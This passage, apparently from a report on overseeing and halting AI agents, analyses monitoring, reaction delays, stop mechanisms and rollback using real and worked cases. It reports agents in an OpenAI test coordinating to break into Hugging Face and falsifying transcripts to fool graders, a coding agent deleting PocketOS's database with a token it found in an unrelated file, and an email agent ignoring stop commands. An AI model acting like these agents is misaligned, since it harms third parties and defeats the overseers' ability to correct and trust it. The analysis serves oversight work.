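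The retailer could monitor only the 960 calls a day that change data. With the same error rates, and if the bad call always changes data, it would get 9.6 false alerts a day, and roughly one alert in 12 would be real. Reviewing the alerts would take about half an hour a day. But the monitor would miss harm the agent did in other ways, such as emailing a supplier's price list to a competitor.

Another option is to pass all 192.9 alerts to a stronger monitor. If it removed 95 per cent of the false alerts and kept 95 per cent of the real ones, about 10.5 alerts a day would reach a person, and again about one in 12 would be real. OpenAI's stages work this way, so the company can use the most computing power on the few cases that need it. But this estimate depends on the two monitors making different mistakes. If the forged email misleads both, the stronger monitor will dismiss the real alert.

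### Agents that watch other agents

Kolt is both most hopeful and most worried about using AI to monitor AI. He quotes the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price on the "basic tautological challenge" of having people monitor systems built to outperform people. An AI monitor could keep up with an agent's speed and scale, a possibility AI researchers study as scalable oversight. But such a monitor shares the weaknesses of the agents it watches, and Kolt thinks it may also lead people to trust and rely on agents more, so a failure could do widespread and lasting damage.

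Economists have studied a similar arrangement among people. In *Monitoring Agents with Other Agents* (1990), which Kolt cites, Hal Varian pointed out that principals often get agents to monitor each other. For example, the authorities offer rewards to citizens who turn in criminals. This works because the people closest to an activity often know things about it that the principal does not.

An AI monitor has the same advantage, since it can read every message the agent received. Unlike Varian's informant, it doesn't want a reward, so the retailer can't improve a careless monitor by paying it. The retailer has to test it instead, for instance by planting forged emails and counting how many it catches. Human informants may also protect their friends. The closest equivalent in software is a monitor that misses an agent's mistakes because both are copies of the same model and share a weakness.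 A monitor from a different provider reduces this risk, though models trained on much the same text may still make the same mistakes. Researchers have also shown that an agent, or whoever wrote the text it reads, can sometimes deceive a monitor.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators then had to work out from the records what more than a thousand agents had done. The test, ExploitGym, requires an agent to break into software through a particular flaw and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. The agents looked for ways to cheat, found one another through Artifactory and began to cooperate.

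OpenAI had several early signals:

| Date in 2026 | What the records showed | What people made of it |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool detected an agent scanning the internal network | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and found agents using Artifactory as a message board, but advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the collapse of Artifactory under heavy use | Staff found that someone had gained administrator access, rebuilt the system and resumed testing on 7 July |
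| 11–13 July | Agents entered Hugging Face's servers | Hugging Face detected an intruder but could not identify the model behind it |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual activity at OpenAI | Staff saw no connection with Hugging Face |
| 20 July | Stolen passwords and keys at OpenAI matched those Hugging Face had replaced | OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses that the company missed some of these signs and failed to act on others. The alert of 27 June is the most instructive because the monitor worked and people found the message board two weeks before the break-in, but they decided that the test could continue. According to OpenAI, when staff investigated again in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not understand the significance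 of the agents' communication. OpenAI now requires staff to pause an activity unless they can show the alarm is false, which addresses this mistake more directly than a better detector would.

Hugging Face had a record of the attackers' actions but not of their reasoning. It uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and combining several signals exposed the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that AI agents then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days. The company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own computers. A deployer that plans to analyse its logs with AI should find out before an incident whether the model will process them.

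Hugging Face later published a technical timeline, which the security expert Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The timeline covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, which the company recovered from logs the agents had left on an outside computing service.

### What the independent investigators could establish

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August and published their findings on 26 August, the day OpenAI released its report. OpenAI gave them two main records. One was a copy of the message board, whose 1.2 million entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long, each recording the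 actions and reasoning of a single run.

From these they established that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack, and they could trace a discovery from the agent that made it to the agents that used it. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them to the board. The next morning the same agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal private files, and within hours most of the agents active on the board had joined in.

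The investigators also checked how complete their records were, using a method any auditor could use. They picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board, but that the transcripts they held captured only a little over 90 per cent of it. Some transcripts broke off early, and others lost pieces when an agent's computing environment restarted. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed the times and checked their method against 20 exact ones that OpenAI retrieved.

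Some agents falsified parts of the record by making a transcript show one command while another ran, because they wrongly expected the test's scoring system to read their transcripts and disqualify cheats. Wijk and colleagues found such substitutions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, all of them small trials and easy to spot. OpenAI, however, wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs. Either way, the case supports having separate software write the log.

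Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts in six days, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. They used roughly $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. The AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages and made mistakes that took the investigators some time to notice. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The AI analyst's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second AI analyst, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have exaggerated how worrying the behaviour was.

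This is the clearest public evidence for Kolt's worry, and some of it also supports his hope. The investigators think a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. They also think they could not have done the investigation in the time available without AI. They saw no sign that the AI analysts had lied, but were not confident they would have noticed.

The investigators don't know why many agents stopped early on 12 July. They think it unlikely that agents deleted or altered messages on the message board, but can't rule it out, because agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the board by 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied it. The investigators saw only one transcript from before the rebuild of 6 July, and had to accept OpenAI's word that nothing critical was missing from the days in between.

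The investigators and the companies also disagree about why the agents attacked. Hugging Face inferred that they wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI describes the attack in much the same way. Wijk and colleagues, who had read the messages and reasoning traces, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring system worked so that they could fool it. The difference hardly matters for closing the hole in Hugging Face's servers, but it matters for designing the next test, because locking away the answers would not stop an agent that is trying to learn how the test is scored.

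## Whether a person can intervene in time

The investigators who examined OpenAI's records could spend six days on them because the attack on Hugging Face was already over. Someone who wants to stop an agent before it does harm has much less time. The time to intervene runs from the start of an action to the last moment when stopping it would prevent the harm. In the retailer's case it is 20 minutes, because the agent changes the supplier's bank details at 10.00 and pays the fraudster at 10.20. If the finance manager first opens the log when the agent's working day ends at 17.00, she is 6 hours and 40 minutes too late.

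### How much gets through before a stop

Nobody stops an agent the instant it goes wrong. Someone has to notice the problem and decide what to do, and then the stop has to take hold. The agent keeps working all the while, so

actions completed = rate × (time to notice + time to decide + time to halt)

Suppose an alert reaches the finance manager 1 minute after the agent changes the bank details. She spends 10 minutes finding the email and telephoning the supplier, and the software company's switch takes 1 minute to halt the agent. At two data changes a minute, the agent makes

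2 × (1 + 10 + 1) = 24

further changes before it stops. It also sends a payment every five minutes, so about two payments go out. The manager still beats the deadline by eight minutes and saves the €8,640. Most of the 24 changes are probably harmless, but if she doesn't know how far the fault extends, somebody has to check them all.

The table shows how the result changes with each delay, in minutes.

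| Arrangement | Notice | Decide | Halt | Data changes | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1 | 10 | 1 | 24 | 2.4 |
| The alert arrives twice as fast | 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 23 | 2.3 |
| The switch works instantly | 1 | 10 | 0 | 22 | 2.2 |
| The manager decides in 2 minutes | 1 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 0.8 |
| The manager halts the agent first and investigates afterwards | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0.4 |
| No alert; the manager opens the log at 17.00 | 420 | – | – | 840 | 84 |

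Deciding takes most of the 12 minutes, so a faster alarm or switch helps very little. Halting the agent before investigating works much better, but then every false alarm stops the agent for as long as the investigation lasts. At 10 minutes each, the 192 false alerts a day in the earlier example would stop the agent for 32 hours in an eight-hour day. The retailer can practically halt first only if false alarms are rare or the halt is narrow, such as holding payments to one supplier while the agent carries on with the others.

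The rate in the formula is an average, and agents often work in bursts. If the agent were updating a long list of addresses and all 40 of its calls each minute changed data, it would make 480 changes in 12 minutes. OpenAI's targets for its own agents are 30 minutes to raise an alert and another 30 to establish whether it is false. An agent this fast could make 2,400 calls in that hour.

Running several agents at once multiplies the total. If the retailer had ten such agents with the same fault, and a single decision stopped them all after 12 minutes, they would make 240 changes and 24 payments before stopping. If each agent had a different problem and the manager dealt with the alerts one at a time, the others would keep working while she investigated. The first agent would stop after 12 minutes and the tenth after 102, and together they would make 1,140 changes, nearly five times as many.

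All these figures assume that harm builds up with the number of actions, so the formula doesn't help when one action does all the damage. The agent could email the whole supplier database to an outsider in one tool call, and it would hardly matter whether it then made 24 more changes or none. The only useful comparison in that case is between the total delay and the time to intervene, which may be a second or two for a single call.

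### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a stockbroker that handled about 10 per cent of trading in listed American shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of an error in its trading software. The software involved no AI agent, but the case is useful because the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the delays in detail. The facts below come from the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

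Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, and a technician missed one of them. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so when customers' orders arrived with that setting, that server ran Power Peg. The function was supposed to stop once it had filled an order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted how much had been filled and never retested the function. The server kept sending orders without limit.

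In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million transactions in 154 stocks, or roughly 89,000 a minute. This left it with unintended positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold.

Knight could have noticed the problem before trading began. From 8.01 that morning, before the market opened at 9.30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the order system and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. Nobody used them to diagnose the problem after the market opened.

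Finding the cause took longer than noticing the problem. Senior staff saw unusual positions building up as soon as the market opened, but they couldn't tell where these came from because the account they appeared in collected trades from several sources. The monitoring screen raised no automatic alerts, did not show each account's limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight's engineers tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which caused the old function to run on those too.

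If the loss built up evenly, each minute cost Knight about $10 million, and disconnecting after five minutes would have limited the loss to roughly $51 million. This is a rough estimate because the final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight got rid of the shares. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Without it, they kept looking for the cause, which they did not need to know before disconnecting.

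Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading. It fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems could send wrong orders. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case over the 2012 failure, the first the SEC (2013) brought under its rule on brokers' access to markets.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

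PocketOS, a small American company that makes software for car rental firms, lost its main database to a single tool call on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The company was using Cursor, a programming agent, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in a test environment, the agent came across a login credential that did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. It looked for an access token (a string of characters that authorises requests), found one in an unrelated file and used it to send the delete command. The volume held both the live database and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds, according to Crane.

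Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He explains that the request had a valid token, so Railway's API carried it out as it would have for any other software. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately. In a support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee gives the same explanation to another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April.

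Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Crane could have chosen a safer token. Crane says he created the token to manage web domains, had no idea that it could delete volumes, and could not have restricted it because every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab says Railway did offer narrower tokens but this one covered the whole account, though he concedes that the process of creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. NDTV's *Startup Founder Claims Claude AI Agent Wiped Company's Database* (2026) says the token was made for domains but had "full root access". In all three accounts, a token created for a small job could delete everything.

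Accounts of the recovery differ mainly because they date from different times. Crane wrote more than 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. He had gone back to a three-month-old backup and was rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, while rental firms had customers arriving to collect cars. NDTV likewise reports the loss of three months of data. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, reports a 30-hour outage and says the company got its data back two days later. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces Crane's message of 27 April saying that Railway had recovered the data, and Abdelwahab says the customer has all of it back. PocketOS probably worked with old data for about three days and then recovered everything from a source it hadn't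 known about and couldn't reach on its own.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within 10 minutes of the deletion, but the deletion had taken nine seconds. If Railway had applied the 48-hour delay it used for deletions on its website, there would have been more than 47 hours left to stop it. The agent would have made the same mistake either way, so the time to intervene depended on how Railway had built the tool. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to deletions through the programming interface.

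There may also have been an earlier chance to intervene, when the agent searched unrelated files for a token. An agent working in a test environment had no obvious reason to do this, and software that blocked or flagged the search could have prevented the deletion. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab says how long the search took, so it is unclear whether a person could have stepped in then.

### Why people watch automation poorly

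Having somebody watch the agent all day might shorten the delay in noticing a problem, but people become less likely to detect a brief target the longer they watch for it. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a review of the research, reports that Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to find out why British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar screens. His laboratory studies, and many later ones, found this decline.

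Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) argued that automating an industrial process can add to the problems of its human operators. Designers automate the routine work and leave people responsible for abnormal conditions, so operators spend much of their time waiting and watching. Drawing on Mackworth's work, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens (quoted in the blog post *Ironies of automation*, 2020). She concluded that an automatic alarm has to do the watching, and asked who would notice if the alarm failed.

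The retailer's agent starts at 9.00 and changes the bank details at 10.00. By then, a person watching from the start would have been past Bainbridge's limit for half an hour, and would have seen a new change every 30 seconds, nearly all of them correct.

Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review 75 years of this research and explain how psychologists have analysed it with signal detection theory. The theory separates two reasons for missing a target. The observer may have become worse at telling targets from everything else, or more reluctant to report one. To separate them, researchers need the hit rate (the share of real targets the observer reports) and the false alarm rate (the share of harmless items the observer reports by mistake). The usual measure of the ability to tell them apart is

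d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a rate into a distance from the middle of the normal, bell-shaped curve.

Suppose a reviewer at the retailer starts the morning by catching 90 per cent of forged bank details and wrongly flagging 10 per cent of genuine ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.6. Two hours later he catches only 70 per cent of the forgeries. If he now flags 2 per cent of the genuine details, d′ is still about 2.6. He can tell forged from genuine as well as before but has become more reluctant to raise the alarm, perhaps because he has seen so few forgeries. If he still flags 10 per cent, d′ has fallen to 1.8 and he has become worse at telling them apart. Reminding him how much a missed forgery costs might make him less reluctant, but if his sensitivity has fallen, he probably needs a break or a clearer screen.

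People who don't watch continuously have a different problem when an alarm calls them in. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly must act on minimal information. The finance manager's 10 minutes to decide may therefore be too short if she hasn't looked at the agent's work for weeks. Over time she may also forget how to do the work herself, since people learn a process best by running it and seeing the results.

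Crootof, Kaminski and Price identified the challenge of having people monitor systems built to outperform them. The challenge remains even if the supervisor is alert and rested, because he will often be wrong when he overrules such a system. Suppose the agent gets 99 per cent of its 960 daily changes right, and a reviewer who checks all of them catches 80 per cent of the bad ones but rejects 5 per cent of the good ones. The agent alone would make about 10 mistakes a day. With the reviewer there would be about 50, because he lets through about 2 bad changes and rejects about 48 good ones.

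The retailer gains from a reviewer even if he makes five times as many mistakes as the agent, because a rejected change only has to wait until somebody telephones the supplier, while a wrongly approved one can cost €8,640. The call also gives the reviewer information the agent doesn't have. If his decisions were final, the retailer might be better off without him. The objection to a less accurate reviewer is much stronger where a wrong refusal does as much harm as a wrong approval, as it might with an urgent hospital admission, or where the reviewer sees only what the agent sees.

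### What an overseer needs

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, apply signal detection to AI oversight more generally. They describe monitoring as a search for cues, in which an overseer gathers evidence of a problem until there is enough to justify intervening. They list three preconditions for successful monitoring (available information, detection and interpretation) and two for successful intervention (capability and feasibility). The table applies these preconditions to Knight's 45 minutes and to the retailer.

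| Precondition | What it means | At Knight Capital | For the payment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available information | The relevant signs reach the overseer in time | Emails named the fault 89 minutes before trading, but no control compared orders sent with orders received | An alert goes out whenever the agent takes new bank details from an email |
| Detection | The overseer notices them | Staff did not usually read those emails | The alert doesn't arrive among routine messages |
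| Interpretation | The overseer judges correctly what they mean | The screen did not show limits, and the account mixed trades from several sources | The alert includes the old account, the new account and the email |
| Capability | The overseer has the authority, skill and willingness to act | Staff had no guidance on when to disconnect | The manager may halt payments without asking anyone |
| Feasibility | A suitable intervention exists and works in the circumstances | The attempted repair spread the fault | The manager can hold one supplier's payments and let the rest go |

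Knight fell short on every row, but doing better on any one of several rows might have prevented most of the loss. For example, if somebody had read the emails, nobody would have needed to interpret the screen.

Gaube and colleagues point out that the time between a warning and the failure limits what an overseer can do, but they do not set a minimum time. They tried their template for documenting oversight on four cases, including air traffic control and automated insulin delivery. These trials tested whether the template was usable, not whether it reduces harm. In the hiring case, writing down who did what exposed a risk that two official overseers would each leave the decision to the other. The retailer would run the same risk if its alerts went to a shared mailbox.

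The framework also covers oversight that does not happen in real time. Developers can look for patterns across weeks of activity and retrain a system, and compliance staff can enforce rules and contracts. A finance manager who reads the log at 17.00 is too late to stop the 10.20 payment, but she may still stop the agent paying the same account the next day. But Gaube and colleagues warn that appointing an overseer who cannot prevent harm creates an illusion of control and can make the overseer a scapegoat when something goes wrong. The finance manager would be in this position if the retailer named her as the agent's supervisor and gave her only the evening log.

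### Machines that watch and limits set in advance

The usual answer to the problem of speed is to have software watch the agent and people decide beforehand what it may do, so that no one has to react at the agent's speed. A commentary on Mondaq, a website for legal and business articles, takes this view. Its author used to advise companies to keep a person in the loop and have a kill switch, but now thinks this is impossible for the most complex agents with the most serious consequences. He wants machines to follow what the agent does and turn it into warnings that people can act on, as safety systems in factories do. He thought the tools for this were at least a year away. Gaube and colleagues write that real-time human oversight may be infeasible for systems of several interacting agents, and that these systems may need guardrails before deployment.

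The reply is largely right about noticing and halting, because a program can check every change in a fraction of a second and doesn't tire after half an hour. Deciding is the slowest step, and setting limits in advance lets people do it when they aren't in a hurry. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. At that morning's average pace, the unwanted positions would have passed the limit in about a second.

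An automatic stop still depends on the monitor that triggers it, so false alarms interrupt the business and harmful actions the monitor misses go through without human review. Limits also block only what someone anticipated, and the fraudulent payment complied with every limit the retailer had set.

After the agent is stopped, a person still has to decide when to restart it, and this decision involves all the difficulties that Bainbridge described. Suppliers are waiting for their money, the manager has little idea what went wrong, and the pressure to restart the agent grows by the hour. If she restarts it too soon, the fault may return. The person who set a limit months earlier also has to answer for cases they never saw.

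To prevent a single harmful action, the software has to check the request before the tool carries it out. A monitor that reads the log is too late, however fast it is. It would have found the PocketOS deletion within a second but could only have reported it.

### Measuring the delays by drill

The 1, 10 and 1 minutes in the example are assumptions, and a deployer has no reason to trust its own assumptions about how quickly its staff react. It can measure the delays with a drill. For the retailer, this might work as follows:

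1. An auditor creates a dummy supplier whose bank account belongs to the retailer, with an invoice for one euro.
2. Without warning the person on duty, the auditor sends the agent a forged email with new bank details for the dummy supplier. If the agent rejects the email, the auditor edits the record directly so that the alert still goes out.
3. The auditor notes four times: when the record changed, when a person opened the alert, when that person ordered a stop, and when the agent made its last tool call.
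4. The three intervals between these times are the delays. The auditor also counts the changes and payments in the log between the first time and the last, and compares them with the formula's prediction. If the log has many more, the agent was working in a burst or the stop did not reach everything.

A single drill at a quiet time reveals little. The auditor should repeat it at lunchtime, late on a Friday and while the finance manager is on holiday, and should pay more attention to the slowest results than to the average. Suppose ten drills give total delays of 6, 7, 8, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 14 and 65 minutes. The average of 15 minutes is within the 20 minutes available, but in the 65-minute drill the only person who could stop the agent was at lunch, and a real fraudster would have got the money. The estimate of one failure in ten is also very rough, because with so few drills the true failure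 rate could be below 1 per cent or above 40 per cent.

The deployer can then turn the formula round. If the retailer decides that it could check and correct at most 10 wrong changes by hand, the total delay must not exceed

10 ÷ 2 = 5 minutes.

With an average of 15 minutes, the operator would have to let staff halt the agent first and investigate afterwards, or slow it to a third of its present speed.

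Staff who expect a drill may react faster than they would to a real alert, or dismiss a real alert as another exercise. But regular planted cases make forgeries less rare, which may keep reviewers from becoming reluctant to report them. Drill results also go out of date. If the software company doubles the agent's speed in an update, 48 changes will go through in the same 12 minutes.

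## Stopping an agent and undoing what it did

A drill like this ends when the agent makes its last tool call, but the agent's effects may continue. A subagent may still be working, or a bank may be holding a payment the agent ordered ten minutes earlier. To stop an agent completely, the deployer has to know what each stop mechanism leaves running.

### Four ways to stop an agent

Anyone who wants to stop an agent can send it a message, end the program it runs in, revoke its credentials (the passwords, keys and access tokens it uses), or have an outside service refuse its requests.

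| Stop mechanism | What it does | What it may leave running |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the agent to stop | Adds an instruction to the text the model reads | Everything, if the model ignores the instruction or the software delivers it late |
| Ending its process | Shuts down the program that calls the model and sends its requests | Subagents that run as separate programs; scheduled jobs; requests already sent |
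| Revoking its credentials | Makes tools refuse any request that carries them | The agent itself, which may find other credentials; access tokens that stay valid until they expire; orders that a tool has already accepted |
| Closing an outside service to it | Makes one service, such as the bank, refuse its requests | The agent's work with every other tool; orders in that service's queue |

Of these methods, only sending a message needs the model's cooperation. Ending the process is more reliable, although some hosting software automatically restarts a program that stops. Subagents may also keep running. In the retailer's log, a subagent called M2 matched the invoice to an order. If M2 runs as a separate program, ending the main agent's process won't stop it. Revoking a credential that both agents use stops both of them, but if M2 has its own, somebody has to know from the log that M2 exists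 in order to revoke that one too.

Queued transactions have to be cancelled separately from stopping the agent. Suppose the bank accepts payment orders at any time but sends the money only on the hour. A payment that the agent orders at 10.20 leaves at 11.00. If the finance manager ends the agent's process at 10.30, about six payments from the past half-hour are still in the queue, and the bank will send them all unless she cancels them. The delay also gives her 40 more minutes to save the €8,640.

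She should therefore start where the damage would occur. She asks the bank to hold the queue and refuse new orders, revokes the agent's credentials, ends its process, and then searches the log for subagents and scheduled jobs. Ending the process first may erase anything the agent held in memory and had not yet logged.

A badly timed stop can cause harm, which is why Article 14 of the AI Act asks for a halt "in a safe state". In the log entry for the fraudulent payment, the bank took two seconds to answer. If the agent stops during those two seconds, the bank has the order but the retailer's records still show the invoice as due, and the agent may pay it again after a restart. The usual protection is to derive a unique reference from each invoice and have the bank reject a second order with the same reference.

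### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, tried to stop an AI agent by message and failed. The agent, OpenClaw, ran on her own Mac mini. According to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), she had asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". It had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox it deleted more than 200 emails and continued while she sent stop commands from her phone. She ran to the computer and stopped it only when she "killed all the processes on the host", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

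The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes the agent only as having attempted the deletions, but it also reports the ignored commands. It includes Yue's explanation that the agent lost her instruction during compaction. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, the agent's software performs compaction, replacing the older parts with a summary. Yue believes that the size of her real inbox triggered the compaction, according to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*.

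Compaction could explain why the agent started deleting without permission, but it probably doesn't explain why the agent didn't stop, because her stop commands were the newest text in the conversation and a summary normally replaces the oldest. The software may have held her messages until the agent finished its current task, or the model may have read them and carried on anyway. These problems would need different fixes, such as faster message delivery for the first and better instructions for the second.

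Both problems would be fixed if the software around the model watched for a stop command and ended the process itself, without passing the command to the model. If Yue had been able to stop the agent this way from her phone, she would not have needed to run. The agent later apologized and promised that it would not happen again, but this did not protect her, because the promise was also just text in a conversation and a later summary could drop it too.

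### The trading pause of May 2010

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices and the futures contracts based on them fell by more than 5 per cent within minutes and then recovered. An automatic five-second pause in trading helped to end the crash. The pause began at 2:45:28 p.m. New York time and applied only to the E-mini S&P 500 future, a contract on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) whose value follows an index of large American companies.

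The fall had built up over about 15 minutes. Mother Jones' *What Caused Flash Crash* (2010) quotes the regulators' final report, which found that one firm's automated program had sold about 35,000 contracts, worth roughly $1.9 billion, in the minutes before the pause. The last part of the fall was far too fast for a person to react. In CME's account, which the SEC published, the price dropped 12.75 points in about half a second, with the final 6 points taking 5 milliseconds.

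Much of that last drop came from stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a chosen level. Each sale can push the price down to the level of the next order, so one sale may set off a cascade. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) describes how the exchange's software guards against this. Before executing the waiting stop-loss orders, the software checks whether they would move the price outside a set range, which for this contract was 6 points in either direction. If they would, it pauses trading before executing them.

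CME Group (2010) says traders used the five-second pause to enter, change or cancel orders. Selling pressure eased, buyers came back, and the price rose once trading resumed. An advisory committee to the regulators agreed that the pause had worked well but said five seconds might not be enough during a big news event, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the pause did not stop the selling program, which kept selling until 2.51 as the market rose. The pause also did not cover individual shares, which trade on other exchanges. Some of these sold for one cent, and trades at such meaningless prices continued for up to ten minutes after the pause began. The New York Stock Exchange had its own mechanism for slowing trading in a falling share, but other exchanges kept trading the same shares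 at full speed. Some people told the regulators that the slowdown made things worse because orders went elsewhere, while others thought it had helped. Similarly, if an agent has two routes to the same result, blocking one may only lead it to use the other.

CME could write its trigger in advance because the danger showed up in the price, which the exchange already measured continuously. The exchange also held the waiting stop-loss orders, so it could calculate a cascade before it happened. It didn't need to know why the price was falling. A false alarm delayed everybody by only five seconds, so the exchange could make the trigger sensitive. The same software had paused this contract several times during the 2008 financial crisis.

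CME later added a similar control, called Velocity Logic, which pauses trading when a price moves by a set amount within a set time. *Introduction to the CME Globex Velocity Logic* (Hartle, 2023) describes a pause in a stock-index future in December 2022, after lower-than-expected inflation sent prices up sharply. The pause did little harm, although nothing had gone wrong to require it.

For the retailer's agent, no single number goes wrong when a forged email arrives, and someone has to telephone the supplier before payments restart.

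### Restoring, compensating and neither

After an agent stops, the deployer can undo some of the agent's effects by restoring its own system to an earlier state. Other effects remain, but the deployer can compensate for them with a further action. Some effects can be neither undone nor compensated for.

Engineers usually restore a system from a snapshot, a copy of its files or database at a particular moment. This is quick and doesn't require anyone to understand the fault. But it removes all the work done since the snapshot, good and bad, and it changes only the system that was copied.

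Suppose the retailer takes a snapshot of its supplier and invoice records every hour, on the half-hour, and the finance manager discovers the fraud at 17.00. The agent changed the bank details at 10.00, so the last good snapshot is the one from 9.30. In the 450 minutes since then, the agent has made

450 × 2 = 900 changes to data and 450 ÷ 5 = 90 payments.

Restoring the snapshot would remove one bad change and 899 others, most or all of them correct. It would also show those 90 invoices as due, although the bank has already sent the money. If they average €3,000, an agent that started work again with these records would pay out

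90 × €3,000 = €270,000

a second time, unless the bank refused the repeated references. The €8,640 would still be gone.

In this case a compensating transaction is better. This is a new action that cancels the effect of an earlier one, as a refund cancels a charge. The original action stays in the history, along with everything that happened in between. Using entry 2,400 in the log, the manager can restore the old account number with a single edit, then search for other bank details that came from an email.

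Database researchers worked out a general method for this long before AI agents. In a 1987 paper called *Sagas*, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting a long job into steps T₁, T₂ and so on, and writing a compensating step C for each one beforehand. If the job fails after step j, the system runs

Cⱼ, Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₁

so that it compensates for the latest step first. If the agent has recorded an invoice, reserved the money and booked a delivery, the system cancels the delivery, releases the money and then cancels the invoice record. The method requires somebody to have written a compensating step for everything the agent can do. Agents often combine tools in ways that nobody planned, so for some actions there will be none.

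Neither kind of remedy works reliably for leaked data, a settled payment or a sent message. The recipient of a leaked supplier list can promise to delete it, but the retailer can't check. The bank can ask the fraudster's bank to return the money, which helps only if the money is still there. An apology may soften the effect of an insulting message, but the recipient has still read it.

Many such effects can be undone for a short time before they become permanent. An email program can hold messages for thirty seconds before sending them. After the 2010 flash crash, exchanges cancelled trades in shares that had fallen 60 per cent or more from their price at 2.40 p.m. Share trades then took three business days to settle, so the exchanges could cancel them before the shares and money changed hands. Sales at 59 per cent below the earlier price were not cancelled. Even with days to decide, an institution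 that undoes transactions has to set a limit, and people whose transactions fall just short of it bear a loss.

### Rollbacks as a public service

A deployer can restore its own database, but it needs other people's help to reverse an agent's actions elsewhere. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposes shared systems for this, called rollback infrastructure. These would include a mechanism to void or undo an agent's action and a standard way to request it. Banks already void fraudulent transactions, and social media companies take posts down. The paper suggests making such services easier to reach, preparing them for many more requests if attackers often hijack agents, and building them in fields that lack them.

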